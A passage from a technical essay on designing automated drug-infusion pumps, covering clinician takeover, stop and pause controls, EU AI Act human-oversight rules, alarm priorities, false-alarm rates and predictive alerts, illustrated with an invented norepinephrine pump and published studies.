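By 02:26 the line is working again. While it was out, the cuff showed a mean pressure of 61, so the nurse pressed Manual and raised the rate to 16 mL/h. A doctor also gave 250 mL of fluid and a small dose of another vasopressor, phenylephrine, from a hand-held syringe. The pump recorded the 16 mL/h but not the fluid or the phenylephrine.

The FDA recommends that a device prompt the user for treatment given during the interruption, so that it can keep within its safety limits. The invented pump needs answers to four questions:

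1. Is the transducer level with the heart, and does the arterial pressure agree with the cuff?
2. Since 02:14, has the patient had any other drug that affects blood pressure, or any fluid? What, how much and when?
3. Does the syringe still contain the same drug at the same strength?
4. Is the target still 70 mmHg?

The questions don't need to cover the pump's own rates. The second question should offer "none" and "not sure" as answers. Neither should be preselected, because a nurse in a hurry will accept whatever is already ticked. If the answer is "not sure", the pump could be limited to smaller changes for the first ten minutes, by which time most of the effect of a single small dose should have passed.

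The controller then has to resume without a jump in the dose, which control engineers call a *bumpless transfer*. If it had kept accumulating error during the 12 minutes without a signal, and had treated the missing pressure as zero, it would have added 70 × 12 = 840 mmHg-minutes. With an integral constant $K_i$ of 0.01 mL/h per mmHg-minute, this error alone would have raised the dose by 8.4 mL/h the moment the nurse pressed Automatic.

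To avoid this, the pump discards the old sum and calculates a new one that reproduces the nurse's rate. With $u_m$ for the manual rate and $e$ for the present gap between target and pressure, and leaving aside the derivative term, the new sum $I_0$ is

$$I_0 = \frac{u_m - K_p\,e}{K_i}$$

If the pressure is 66 mmHg, the gap is 4 mmHg. With $K_p$ at 0.2 mL/h per mmHg, the proportional term supplies 0.8 mL/h, so the integral term has to supply the other 15.2 mL/h. The pump starts at 16 mL/h and adjusts from there. This also respects the judgement of the nurse, who thought that dose was right a few minutes earlier.

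### Pause, new target and stop

Clinicians often step in before anything has failed. Apart from particular road conditions, the most common reason for taking over among Nordhoff's drivers was that they expected the car to fail or handle a situation badly. The drivers were mostly male Tesla enthusiasts, so the numbers are a poor guide to nurses' behavior, but a nurse may well act on a similar suspicion. If taking over is slow or hard to reverse, nurses have a reason to wait until they are certain.

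A *pause* suits a short disturbance that the clinician can foresee. When a nurse draws blood from the arterial line, the pressure reading is wrong for a minute or so, and the pump should ignore it. A pause button on the invented pump would put it into Hold at the current rate. The main danger is that the nurse is called away and forgets to end the pause. A timer could prompt the nurse after three minutes, but the pump shouldn't resume by itself, because the sampling tap may still be open. The screen must also show "PAUSED BY NURSE 02:40" so a colleague doesn't search for a fault in the line.

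Setting a *new target* is the least disruptive way to step in because it leaves the loop running. But norepinephrine acts with a delay, so a physician who raises the target from 70 to 75 sees almost no change in the first minute and may raise it again to 80. Showing "TARGET 75, ALLOW 5 MIN" beside the pressure would help. Some staff will also use the target as a dose control, raising it to 80 because they want the patient to have more drug now. The pump will then keep the pressure at 80 long after the need has passed, unless someone remembers to lower the target.

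A nurse who presses *Stop* may want to stop the automation and keep the drug flowing, or to stop the drug itself. Stopping both is usually safe on a pump that sedates a patient who is breathing unaided. On the invented pump, a single red button that stopped both could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, so the pump needs separate buttons for "MANUAL, KEEP RATE" and "STOP DRUG".

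The second button could ask for confirmation and state the consequence, for example "Pressure may fall within minutes". This would delay the nurse by a second or two when the syringe contains the wrong drug, but that seems acceptable because accidental presses are probably more common. Some drivers in Nordhoff's study accidentally switched off the automation by putting too much force on the steering wheel.

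### When the controller works against a manual dose

A manual dose while the loop is running is harder to handle than a pause or a stop, because the clinician and the device are then both treating the same blood pressure. If the dose comes from another syringe, the controller can detect only its effect. In a hypothetical case, the patient's pressure has fallen to 58 mmHg and a doctor injects phenylephrine by hand just as the pump begins to respond.

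| Minutes after injection | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Norepinephrine rate (mL/h) | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 12, rising | Doctor and pump both respond to the low pressure |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | Phenylephrine takes effect |
| 5 | 91 | 5, falling | The earlier norepinephrine increase adds to it, and the pump cuts its rate |
| 12 | 56 | 7, rising | Phenylephrine has worn off, with too little norepinephrine to replace it |

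The pump worked as programmed and the doctor gave a reasonable dose, but the patient's blood pressure ended lower than it began. A doctor who doesn't notice the falling norepinephrine rate may conclude that the patient needs more phenylephrine, and start the cycle again.

The controller can also undo the effect of a treatment that the doctor meant to last. Suppose a doctor wants a blood pressure of 80 to improve blood flow to the brain, and gives phenylephrine to reach it but leaves the controller's target at 70. The pump then lowers the norepinephrine until the pressure is back at 70. The doctor should have changed the target, and the screen could suggest doing so.

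A button marked "OTHER DRUG GIVEN" would let the pump allow for the dose, for instance by limiting how far it cuts the norepinephrine over the next ten minutes. But clinicians are least likely to press an extra button in an emergency, which is when they give most of these doses, so the pump also needs protection that doesn't depend on the button. A limit on how quickly the infusion rate can fall would soften the drop at 12 minutes. The software could also compare the rise in blood pressure with the rise predicted from the pump's own dose, and display "PRESSURE RISING FASTER THAN EXPECTED. OTHER DRUG GIVEN?" when the two differ widely. This check will sometimes be wrong, because pain also raises blood pressure quickly.

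The most reliable solution is to deliver the manual dose through the device, so the controller has a record of it. This works only when the pump holds the drug the doctor wants.

### Confirming each action or vetoing it

Of the levels of automation described earlier, *confirmation* blocks a change if nobody responds, while a *right of veto*, or override, lets it through.

*Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management* (Rosen, Romig and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which 20 critical care nurses confirmed insulin rates calculated by software. The software took blood sugar values from the patient's record and calculated a new rate, which the nurse accepted or changed and then confirmed at the pump. Each nurse completed six scenarios with the software and six by the hospital's usual method, which involves looking up the values, calculating the hourly change and finding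 the new rate in two tables.

| Measure | Manual calculation | Software with confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rates in 120 scenarios | 20 | 0 |
| Average time per scenario | 83 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Average workload rating | 10.2 | 6.3 |

Some of the manual errors were serious. In six scenarios, nurses changed the rate in the wrong direction, and in two they stopped or paused the insulin when they should have raised it. The nurses who used the protocol most often tended to make more errors, so more practice might not have fixed the problem.

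The study shows that software calculates better than people do, which is useful but not surprising. It doesn't compare confirmation with a veto. Rosen and colleagues also report no scenario in which the software proposed a wrong dose, so the results don't show whether a nurse would have caught one. Some nurses raised this concern themselves and thought they would still have to double-check the software. The researchers left out the second nurse who normally checks each calculation. They also left out blood sugar levels that would call for pausing or stopping the insulin, which are the cases where a clinician's judgement would matter most.

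Whether clinicians should confirm each change probably depends largely on how often the device acts. The insulin protocol calls for one decision an hour, so spending a minute on confirmation is practical. The invented pump can make up to 360 changes an hour. At that rate, confirming every change would take half the nurse's time even at five seconds each, and the nurse would soon be pressing the button without reading. Felippe and colleagues similarly object that confirmation in vasopressor systems reduces some risks of automation but brings back delay and workload.

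A veto avoids that workload, but like any override, it helps only if someone can use it in time. For example, a ten-second countdown on a pump gives no protection when the nurse is at another bed.

The two can work together. The hypothetical pump could adjust the rate freely up to 18 mL/h and require confirmation to go higher. In the earlier example of slow bleeding, the rate reached 18 mL/h at 15:00, so the request would have brought someone to the bed 50 minutes before the pressure alarm sounded. The drawback is that if nobody came, the pressure would start to fall at about 15:00 instead of 15:30. The earlier warning seems worth that risk on a well-staffed unit, but it may not be on a ward where one nurse covers many patients at night.

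### Sedasys: automatic reductions, manual increases

The Sedasys machine gave propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopy and examinations of the upper gut. It let a physician and nurse without training in general anaesthesia use propofol, which the drug's label restricts to people with that training. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes in detail how control passed between the machine and the staff.

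The clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose and delivered it over three minutes. It gave propofol only if oxygen was available. It monitored breathing, blood oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and it tested alertness by using a sound or vibration to prompt the patient to squeeze a handset. Only the clinician could raise the dose, with at least three minutes between increases. The machine could lower it without the clinician's approval.

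The machine responded to possible oversedation in two stages. A yellow alarm, set at 92% for blood oxygen, suspended the propofol, and the machine automatically restarted it at a lower rate when the reading recovered. A red alarm for very low oxygen or stopped breathing also halted the drug, but the clinician then had to restart it. The machine also increased the flow of oxygen as blood oxygen fell.

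This division makes sense because an automatic restart saves work after a mild problem, while a serious problem requires someone to examine the patient before more drug flows. The automatic restart could still surprise a nurse who looks away during a yellow alarm and then finds the infusion running at a rate nobody chose.

The machine kept delivering propofol during red alarms for blood pressure and heart rate. The FDA explains that low blood pressure might come from a reflex during the procedure, in which case reducing sedation might not be the right treatment, so the physician had to decide. Staff therefore had to know that the machine stopped the drug for some red alarms but not others.

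Clinicians could press a button for an extra dose, and did so at least once in 267 of 347 colonoscopies. These doses made up 27% of all the propofol given, so they were a routine part of treatment. The machine had a record of them because they came from the same pump. It enforced a 90-second gap between them but allowed one, with a warning, even when the patient had stopped breathing. This left the final decision with the clinician, but it also meant that a hurried clinician could override the machine with one press when the reason to withhold the drug was strongest.

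In the main trial of 1,000 patients, 5% of colonoscopy patients on Sedasys had a spell of low blood oxygen, compared with 15% of those given the usual sedation. The usual sedation used different drugs, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the automation. Deeper sedation than intended occurred in 12 of 496 Sedasys patients and 5 of 504 others. Though few, these cases worried the FDA because the machine's users weren't trained to manage deep sedation. The FDA approved the machine in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was immediately available and that one team member did nothing but manage the sedation.

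The agency also required an 866-patient study of how staff responded to the alarms. It expected a response to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure could have kept the restriction in place. This standard is demanding, and few manufacturers of automated devices have published anything comparable.

Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that made Sedasys, gave it up in March 2016. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, attribute its failure partly to the rule that the device could lower the dose but not raise it. They also mention a dosing schedule too slow for busy endoscopy units and approval only for up to moderate sedation. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* instead points to lack of demand and opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists. According to Gapinski (2016), the company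 cited its investment priorities and denied that safety played a part. Sedasys was recalled in May 2015, in the most serious recall class, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes the recall to disinfection methods that damaged the plastic.

If Mahmoud and Mason are right, the feature that made the handover cautious also made the machine less attractive to buyers. That would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a safe device can't protect patients if nobody uses it.

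### Changing modes at the start of surgery

Planned handovers get less attention than failures, although they happen in every operation. An automated anaesthesia system may run in one mode while the patient falls asleep and in another during surgery. The anaesthetist has to switch modes by hand while the team is also positioning the patient, giving antibiotics and filling in records.

The system can't easily make this change from vital signs alone, because pain relief has to increase before the first cut, and heart rate and blood pressure respond only afterwards. Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, looked for an earlier cue in surveillance videos of 110 keyhole operations at Kyoto University Hospital. Of the five staff actions they timed, the most useful was draping, when surgeons cover the patient with sterile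 sheets. It began a median of 7.7 minutes before the incision. The surgical team's final safety check comes only a minute or two before the incision, which is too late for the drugs to take effect.

Ito and colleagues then built software that finds the operating table in the picture and checks whether its average colour has turned blue. It detected draping in 95 of 96 videos, with a median timing error of 19 seconds. But the standard deviation of the errors was 166 seconds, so a few must have been much larger. The researchers also excluded videos with transparent drapes and videos where equipment blocked the view of the table, and a system in real use would encounter both.

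The software hasn't controlled any anaesthetic. If it did, even an accurate detection could lead to a bad change of mode. In a quarter of the operations, the incision came more than 9.7 minutes after draping began, and a patient given strong pain relief with no surgery to counter it may develop low blood pressure. A sensible first use would be a prompt, such as "DRAPING DETECTED. START SURGERY MODE?" The anaesthetist can see whether the surgeon is ready, so confirming with a single press would remove most of the risk. It would also make the anaesthetist aware of the new mode, which an automatic change might not.

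### How people perform after taking over

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) compared two levels of automation in a simulated air traffic control task. Over three half-hour sessions, 204 university students, half at each level, had to stop aircraft from coming too close to each other. The lower level highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict and left the decision to the student. The higher level resolved conflicts by itself. Both handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six without warning, so the students had to notice those six and step in.

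Students with the higher level took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed, though they resolved about as many (the difference was not statistically significant). Students with the lower level were more involved, but they also intervened more often when there was no conflict.

The students rated their own state every three minutes. They were less likely to resolve the next missed conflict when they felt busier or more tired than usual, and more likely to resolve it when they trusted the automation more than usual. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found that rising trust slowed people down, but this one didn't reproduce that result, so designing a device around a nurse's level of trust would be unwise on this evidence. The workload finding is easier to believe, and it suggests that a device should delay non-urgent handovers, such as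 a routine recalibration, when the nurse is busy.

The direction of the main result probably holds for clinicians too. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the same pattern across many tasks, with better routine performance but poorer recovery from failures as automation increased. The 12-second figure is less likely to hold. The students had no professional experience, and the researchers themselves call for tests with experts. The automation failed about once every 15 minutes, which kept the students in practice, whereas a hospital pump might work for weeks without a failure. The regular questions may also have helped keep them alert. These differences could make a nurse slower than the students were.

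On the other hand, the automation in the experiment failed silently. A pump that loses its signal sounds an alarm, so the experiment more closely resembles a fault like the slipped transducer, which triggers no alarm. The students also had a much simpler task after taking over. They resolved the conflict by clicking on two aircraft, whereas a nurse has to work out a dose, wait several minutes for the effect and adjust it again. The similar success rates in the experiment are therefore weak evidence that clinicians would manage equally well after either kind of automation.

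A 12-second delay would hardly matter for an emptying syringe, where staff need 12 minutes anyway, but it would matter more for a sedated patient who has stopped breathing. Until someone times clinicians on the actual device, the safer choice is a fallback that protects the patient even if the clinician takes over slowly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these choices compulsory for devices that use artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

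If a learned algorithm controlled the norepinephrine pump, a stop button that cut off the drug would halt the system but put the patient at risk. A button that ended automatic control and kept the current infusion rate would better meet the requirement for a "safe state".

Under the EU AI Act, a medical device counts as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act probably doesn't cover a pump that runs only a simple control formula, because people wrote all of the pump's rules.

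The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. A manufacturer therefore has to check the current consolidated text for both the date and the scope. A device with good handovers will need few changes whichever version applies, since the FDA's recommendations on fallback and takeover already include many of the same measures.

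## Deciding what deserves an alarm, how urgent and when

Clinicians can't take over until they reach the bed, and in a busy unit that often depends on an alarm. But every alarm takes a nurse away from something else, and staff who keep finding nothing wrong will come more slowly. Har-El's *A.1 General guidance*, a copy of the advice in the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8, sets the sensible test that staff should be more likely to notice a problem and respond correctly with the alarm system than without it. A system with too many false alarms can fail that test even if it detects every dangerous event.

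### Severity and speed

The standard sets an alarm's priority by how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responds and how soon the harm could happen. The current priority table comes from IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012).

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
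| Discomfort or minor reversible injury | Medium | Low | Low, no alarm, or an information signal |

Onset refers to when the injury happens, which may be well before anyone can see it. It is "immediate" if harm could develop before a person would usually have time to correct the problem, "prompt" if there is usually just enough time, and "delayed" if there is more time. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, a copy of the reasoning behind the table, gives rough times: seconds to several minutes for immediate, several to many minutes for prompt, and many minutes to hours for delayed.

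According to IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020), staff should interrupt what they are doing for a high-priority alarm, rearrange their current work for a medium-priority one, and plan to respond later to a low-priority one. An *information signal* is a notice, such as a reminder to draw the next blood sample, that staff must not be able to mistake for an alarm.

Five events on the invented blood-pressure pump could fit into the table as follows. Clinicians would have to confirm each judgement for a real device.

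| Event on the invented pump | Possible result | Onset | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The syringe driver jams and no norepinephrine flows | Death | Immediate | High |
| No valid arterial pressure, rate fixed | Death or irreversible injury | Prompt | High |
| The rate has doubled in half an hour at a steady pressure | Death or irreversible injury | Delayed | Medium |
| A nurse's pause has lasted three minutes | Reversible injury | Delayed | Low |
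| The battery will need replacing tomorrow | None yet; a separate alarm covers a nearly flat battery | Delayed | Information signal |

The jammed driver counts as immediate because half the norepinephrine in the blood disappears every two to three minutes. Staff take about ten minutes to fit a new syringe, and by then less than a tenth of the drug is left.

Most serious faults on this pump could kill the patient, so they belong in the top row, where alarms are high priority unless the onset of harm is delayed. The designer can therefore make an alarm less disruptive by giving it earlier. For example, staff need 12 minutes to change an emptying syringe, and the pump warns them when 24 minutes remain at the present rate. Medium priority is enough at that point, because the nurse can finish the current task and then prepare the new syringe. If nobody has responded when 12 minutes remain, the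 alarm should become high priority.

IEC allows a similar step for low-priority alarms, which may stay silent if staff are expected to check the device regularly. If they don't check in time, the alarm should move up to medium or high priority. This escalation would suit a pause that staff have forgotten.

The standard's advice is not entirely consistent. The reasoning in Har-El's copy recommends the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and reserves high priority for the few problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes. Yet the table gives high priority to a fatal problem with a prompt onset, which may leave many minutes to respond. The copy doesn't state its edition, which may explain the mismatch. A manufacturer has to follow the table, but the advice is still a good reason to check whether death is a realistic result or only the worst imaginable one.

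### The sounds introduced in 2020

Before 2020, the standard's alarms for different problems were eight short melodies, which were hard to learn because they had the same rhythm and differed only in their notes. The 2020 amendment introduced two-part alarms. An *auditory pointer* attracts attention, conveys the priority and helps people find the device. An *auditory icon* then indicates the kind of problem with a real-world sound or an imitation of one. The icon for ventilation is a person breathing in and out, for oxygen it is bubbling, and for a power failure it is a power saw that fails to start. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006), in its consolidated 2020 version, lists performance data for three pointers and seven icons.

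Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, compared auditory icons with tonal alarms in a study of 83 volunteers, mostly students. Each volunteer learned three sounds of one kind, then identified them as they played during three scenarios of about four minutes each. Meanwhile, they watched a series of letters and pressed a key whenever one matched the letter two places earlier.

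| Measure | Icons | Tonal alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms identified correctly, apparently out of 12 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| Average response time | 2.9 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

These figures average the results for two ways of learning the sounds, by the name of the problem or by its place in the sequence. The way volunteers learned the sounds made no significant difference. Performance on the letter task also did not differ significantly between icons and tones.

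An improvement of about one alarm in twelve is useful but modest. Edworthy and colleagues expect it might be larger on a real unit with more than three kinds of alarm, but it might be smaller among nurses who have heard the old tones for years. The tonal alarms were also variants made for the experiment, not the old set of melodies. Edworthy led the research that produced the new sounds and sits on the committee revising the standard. Still, the result agrees with earlier work the paper cites, in which people recognised the icons with 80% accuracy after hearing them once and 95–100% after hearing them a few times.

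A device can comply with the 2020 amendment without using the icons, although Edworthy and colleagues describe them as now required. It can instead use tonal alarms that meet the standard's limits on timing and frequency, or another technology, such as a recorded voice, that the manufacturer has validated. This may be one reason manufacturers have been slow to change. Icons are also difficult to design intuitively, according to *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*.

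The icon chosen for the invented pump affects what the nurse will think of first. When the arterial signal disappears, a sound for the heart and circulation would be safer than an equipment sound, for the same reason that the pump displays a message to check the patient first.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a device checks the patient repeatedly for a dangerous event that is present in one check out of 500. It has a *sensitivity* of 95%, which means it sounds an alarm in 95% of the checks where the event is present. Its *specificity* is 98%, which means it stays silent in 98% of the checks where the event is absent. This sounds like a good detector. With $p$ for the proportion of checks where the event is present, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, the share of alarms that are true is

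$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-c)} = \frac{0.002 \times 0.95}{0.002 \times 0.95 + 0.998 \times 0.02} \approx 0.087$$

Suppose a device makes 50,000 checks for an event that is present in 100 of them. It detects the event 95 times, but it also gives false alarms in 2% of the 49,900 checks when the event is absent, or 998 times. So only about 9% of its alarms are true. At one check a minute, a nurse would hear about 29 false alarms a day and fewer than three true ones.

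Raising sensitivity would hardly help. If the device caught every event, the share of true alarms would rise only to 9.1%. To make half the alarms true at the present sensitivity, the designer would have to raise specificity from 98% to about 99.8%. The formula treats each check as a separate alarm, but on a real device one loose sensor can spoil fifty checks in a row and set off a single alarm.

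Designers can remove false alarms by waiting to see if the problem lasts, by requiring a second signal to confirm it, or by setting a stricter limit. The table shows the effect of each on the same 50,000 checks. The delay figure is based on a measured reduction described below, and the other two rows use invented but plausible values.

| Design | True alarms | Events missed | False alarms | Share true | Warning time lost |
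|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | 998 | 9% | None |
| 19-second delay | 95 | 5 | 329 | 22% | 19 seconds |
| Second signal must agree | 86 | 14 | 100 | 46% | Half a minute or more for an arm cuff |
| Stricter limit, 55 mmHg instead of 60 | 85 | 15 | 250 | 25% | About 9 minutes in the slow bleed |

Requiring a second signal to confirm the first gives the highest share of true alarms but nearly triples the number of missed events. These figures assume that the second signal has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and fails independently of the first. Real signals often fail together. For example, shivering can disturb both an arm cuff and a finger sensor, and their agreement is then much weaker evidence of a real event. Checking a second signal that is already measured continuously, such as the heart's electrical activity, adds almost no delay.

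The stricter limit delays the alarm only briefly when pressure collapses within a minute, but much longer when pressure declines slowly. In the earlier example of bleeding, pressure fell from 70 to 59 mmHg in the 20 minutes after the pump reached its maximum rate. At that speed, a further 5 mmHg drop takes nine minutes, in addition to the time the pump had already hidden the bleeding.

### How long an alarm can wait

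For *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009) observed a medical intensive care unit for 200 hours and recorded 1,214 alarms. Staff ignored 41% of them, and another 36% led to no useful action. The researchers calculated that a 14-second delay before each alarm sounded would have removed half of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay would have removed two thirds.

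Lengthening the delay by five seconds removed another sixth of the unnecessary alarms, which seems worthwhile for most events. But the researchers applied the delays to recorded alarms, so the study can't show whether staff would have responded better to the remaining ones. The table is also based on the assumption that a delay loses no true alarms. A dangerous dip that lasts ten seconds would no longer trigger an alarm, and several such dips in an hour may matter even if each one corrects itself.

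Smoothing a signal has a similar effect to a delay. AlertWatch, which sends alerts to hospital staff, uses the median of recent values to reduce false readings (Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues, 2021, *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*). Suppose a device takes the median of the last five readings, taken one minute apart. A single false reading can't change the median much, but a real fall in pressure has to appear in three of the five readings before the median drops, so the alarm comes two minutes late.

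Delays also add up across equipment. If a monitor averages pressure over 10 seconds, waits 19 seconds and sends the alarm through a network that takes another 5, a nurse at another bed hears it about half a minute after the event. IEC requires manufacturers to state the delays of alarms sent between devices in the instructions for use, but someone at the hospital still has to add them together.

A closed-loop device has an extra reason to delay an alarm, because the controller may correct the problem before anyone arrives. The invented pump could let a pressure of 58 last a minute before sounding the alarm, since a higher rate of norepinephrine may already be on its way. At a pressure of 45, the alarm should sound within seconds. The designer can base the delay on how far the pressure has fallen, and remove it when the pump is at its maximum rate and can do no more to raise the pressure.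 An alarm for a jammed syringe driver needs no such delay either, because waiting won't improve the patient's condition.

### How many alarms staff hear

The IEC defines *alarm fatigue* as a situation in which frequent alarms desensitise a person, so that they respond late, inadequately or not at all. Infusion pumps produce many of these alarms. Waterson's *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* analysed event logs recorded between 2000 and 2017 from 1,183 pumps in European hospitals.

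The paper gives an average of 4.5 alarms per infusion in critical care, but this figure is misleading because it weights four types of unit equally. The children's unit had 8.6 alarms per infusion but accounted for only 904 of the 187,441 infusions. Dividing all 467,437 alarms by all the infusions gives about 2.5 alarms per infusion, which is still clearly higher than the whole-hospital figure of 1.4.

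| Alarm in critical care | Share of all pump alarms |
|---|---|
| Blockage between pump and patient | 29% |
| Callback (pump left idle) | 29% |
| Infusion nearly finished | 23% |
| Everything else | 19% |

Over a quarter of the alarms therefore came from pumps that weren't running. The pumps also used the same sound for a given fault whatever drug was in them, so a blocked antibiotic sounded like blocked norepinephrine. A nurse had to look at the pump to learn which drug the alarm concerned. Making alarms distinguish between drugs is probably the easiest improvement for a designer, because the pump already has the drug's name in memory whenever staff select it from the library, as they did for about two thirds of the infusions.

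For adrenaline, norepinephrine, dobutamine and dopamine, Waterson found that average response times were generally shorter than the time it takes for half the drug to disappear from the blood. But many responses were slow. An earlier study cited in the paper found that 3% of pump alarms went unanswered for more than four minutes, which at three alarms an hour would mean about two such delays a day. After four minutes without norepinephrine, between about 25% and 40% of the drug remains. Waterson worked for the company that made the pumps, and the paper recommends pump features that the company sells. The counts came from automatic logs, so they are less open to bias than the recommendations.

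Automating a treatment doesn't necessarily reduce the number of alarms. In *Comparative analysis of fully automated vs. conventional ventilation in postoperative cardiac surgery*, van Haren, Nabben and colleagues (2025) used data from a trial that randomly assigned 220 patients to INTELLiVENT-ASV or conventional ventilation after heart surgery. They counted alarms and interventions for the first three hours, or until the breathing tube came out if that was sooner.

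| Per hour of monitoring | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Critical alarms | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Manual changes to ventilation | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Manual interventions to manage alarms | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Nurses also rated the automated mode higher, at 8 out of 10 against 7. The number of alarms hardly differed, but nurses touched the ventilator about two fewer times an hour with automation. They made roughly one alarm-related intervention for every three alarms, compared with one for every two without it. The ventilator may have corrected the cause before the nurse had to, or nurses may have left more alarms alone because they trusted the device. The counts fit either explanation. If the ventilator was correcting the cause, it could wait longer before sounding an alarm for a problem it is already fixing, but if nurses were leaving alarms alone out of trust, fewer alarms would give them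 even less reason to check it.

A manufacturer who wants to cut useless alarms has to decide what counts as useful. IEC calls an alarm *clinically actionable* if experts would agree that someone has to act within the time its priority implies, and it counts examining the patient as acting. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which counts only interventions against a patient's deterioration and leaves out assessing the patient or changing alarm limits. If the invented pump's rate doubles and a doctor examines the patient and finds no bleeding, the alarm was useful by IEC's definition but not by the narrower one. A team that used the narrower definition to cut alarms could remove the pump's best early warning.

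### Alerts that predict an event

An alert can also try to predict a problem, which gives staff more time but makes errors more likely. Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index is a number from 0 to 100 that software calculates from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. When it is high, mean arterial pressure will probably soon fall below 65 mmHg. *Machine-learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* (Hatib et al., 2018) reported 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity 15 minutes before hypotension, and 92% for both 5 minutes before.

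By the same false-alarm arithmetic, if low pressure followed within 15 minutes in 5% of checks, those figures would mean that only about 26% of alerts were true. That may be acceptable if clinicians respond by looking at the patient, but less so if they respond by giving a drug.

Two small trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index, which predicts low blood pressure during surgery, had different results. *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge and colleagues, 2020) randomised 68 surgical patients. Those whose anaesthetists used the index had low pressure for a median of 8 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes under usual care. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020) randomised 214 patients and found no difference. About half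 of the alerts in that trial led to no treatment. The researchers suggest that the warning was too short, the treatment instructions were too complicated or the clinicians ignored the alerts. Even an accurate prediction helps little if nobody has decided beforehand how to respond to it.

Researchers also dispute how accurate the index is. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) argue in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated Due to Selection Bias* that the original validation made the task too easy. Its examples of patients who were not about to have low pressure all had a mean pressure above 75 mmHg, which left out stable patients between 65 and 75, the hardest to judge. On those data, an alarm that sounded whenever mean pressure was below 75 would have produced no false alarms. Mulder and colleagues (2024) later compared the index with a plain pressure threshold in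 surgical patients and found the two equally effective at predicting low pressure (*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension during Noncardiac Surgery Compared to a Mean Arterial Pressure Threshold*).

This criticism seems right, but it doesn't contradict the successful trial, because an early warning may well help anaesthetists even if a simple threshold would warn them just as well. However, less time with low blood pressure does not guarantee healthier patients. In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues (2025) randomised more than 900 patients in Spain and found no significant difference in moderate or severe kidney injury.

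Relying on the index without new tests would be especially unwise with the invented pump, which holds patients at about 70 mmHg, in the middle of the range that the validation left out. The controller would also prevent many of the falls that the index predicts. The pump's own rate gives a simpler forecast. In the bleeding example, the rising rate already showed at 15:00 that the pump would reach its maximum in half an hour.

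The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) works over hours instead of minutes. It searches hospital records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry and colleagues, 2022) examines its use in five hospitals. TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those, much better than the 9% in the example above. When they confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner than for other patients with sepsis.

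A companion paper, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022), compared death rates among 6,877 patients whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. The rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the study was not randomised. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the ward is quiet or the case is clear, and both could improve survival without the software. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study is better evidence for responding quickly to sepsis than for the system itself.

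Predictive alerts also become harder to judge once staff act on them. If a nurse gives fluid after an alert and the patient's blood pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the fluid prevented a drop or the alert was false. Manufacturers need a comparison group to find out. Bedside alerts should give a forecast, the time it covers and the reading behind it. With "RATE RISING, MAXIMUM IN ABOUT 30 MIN", for example, the nurse can check the rate.

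### When the pump and the monitor both sound

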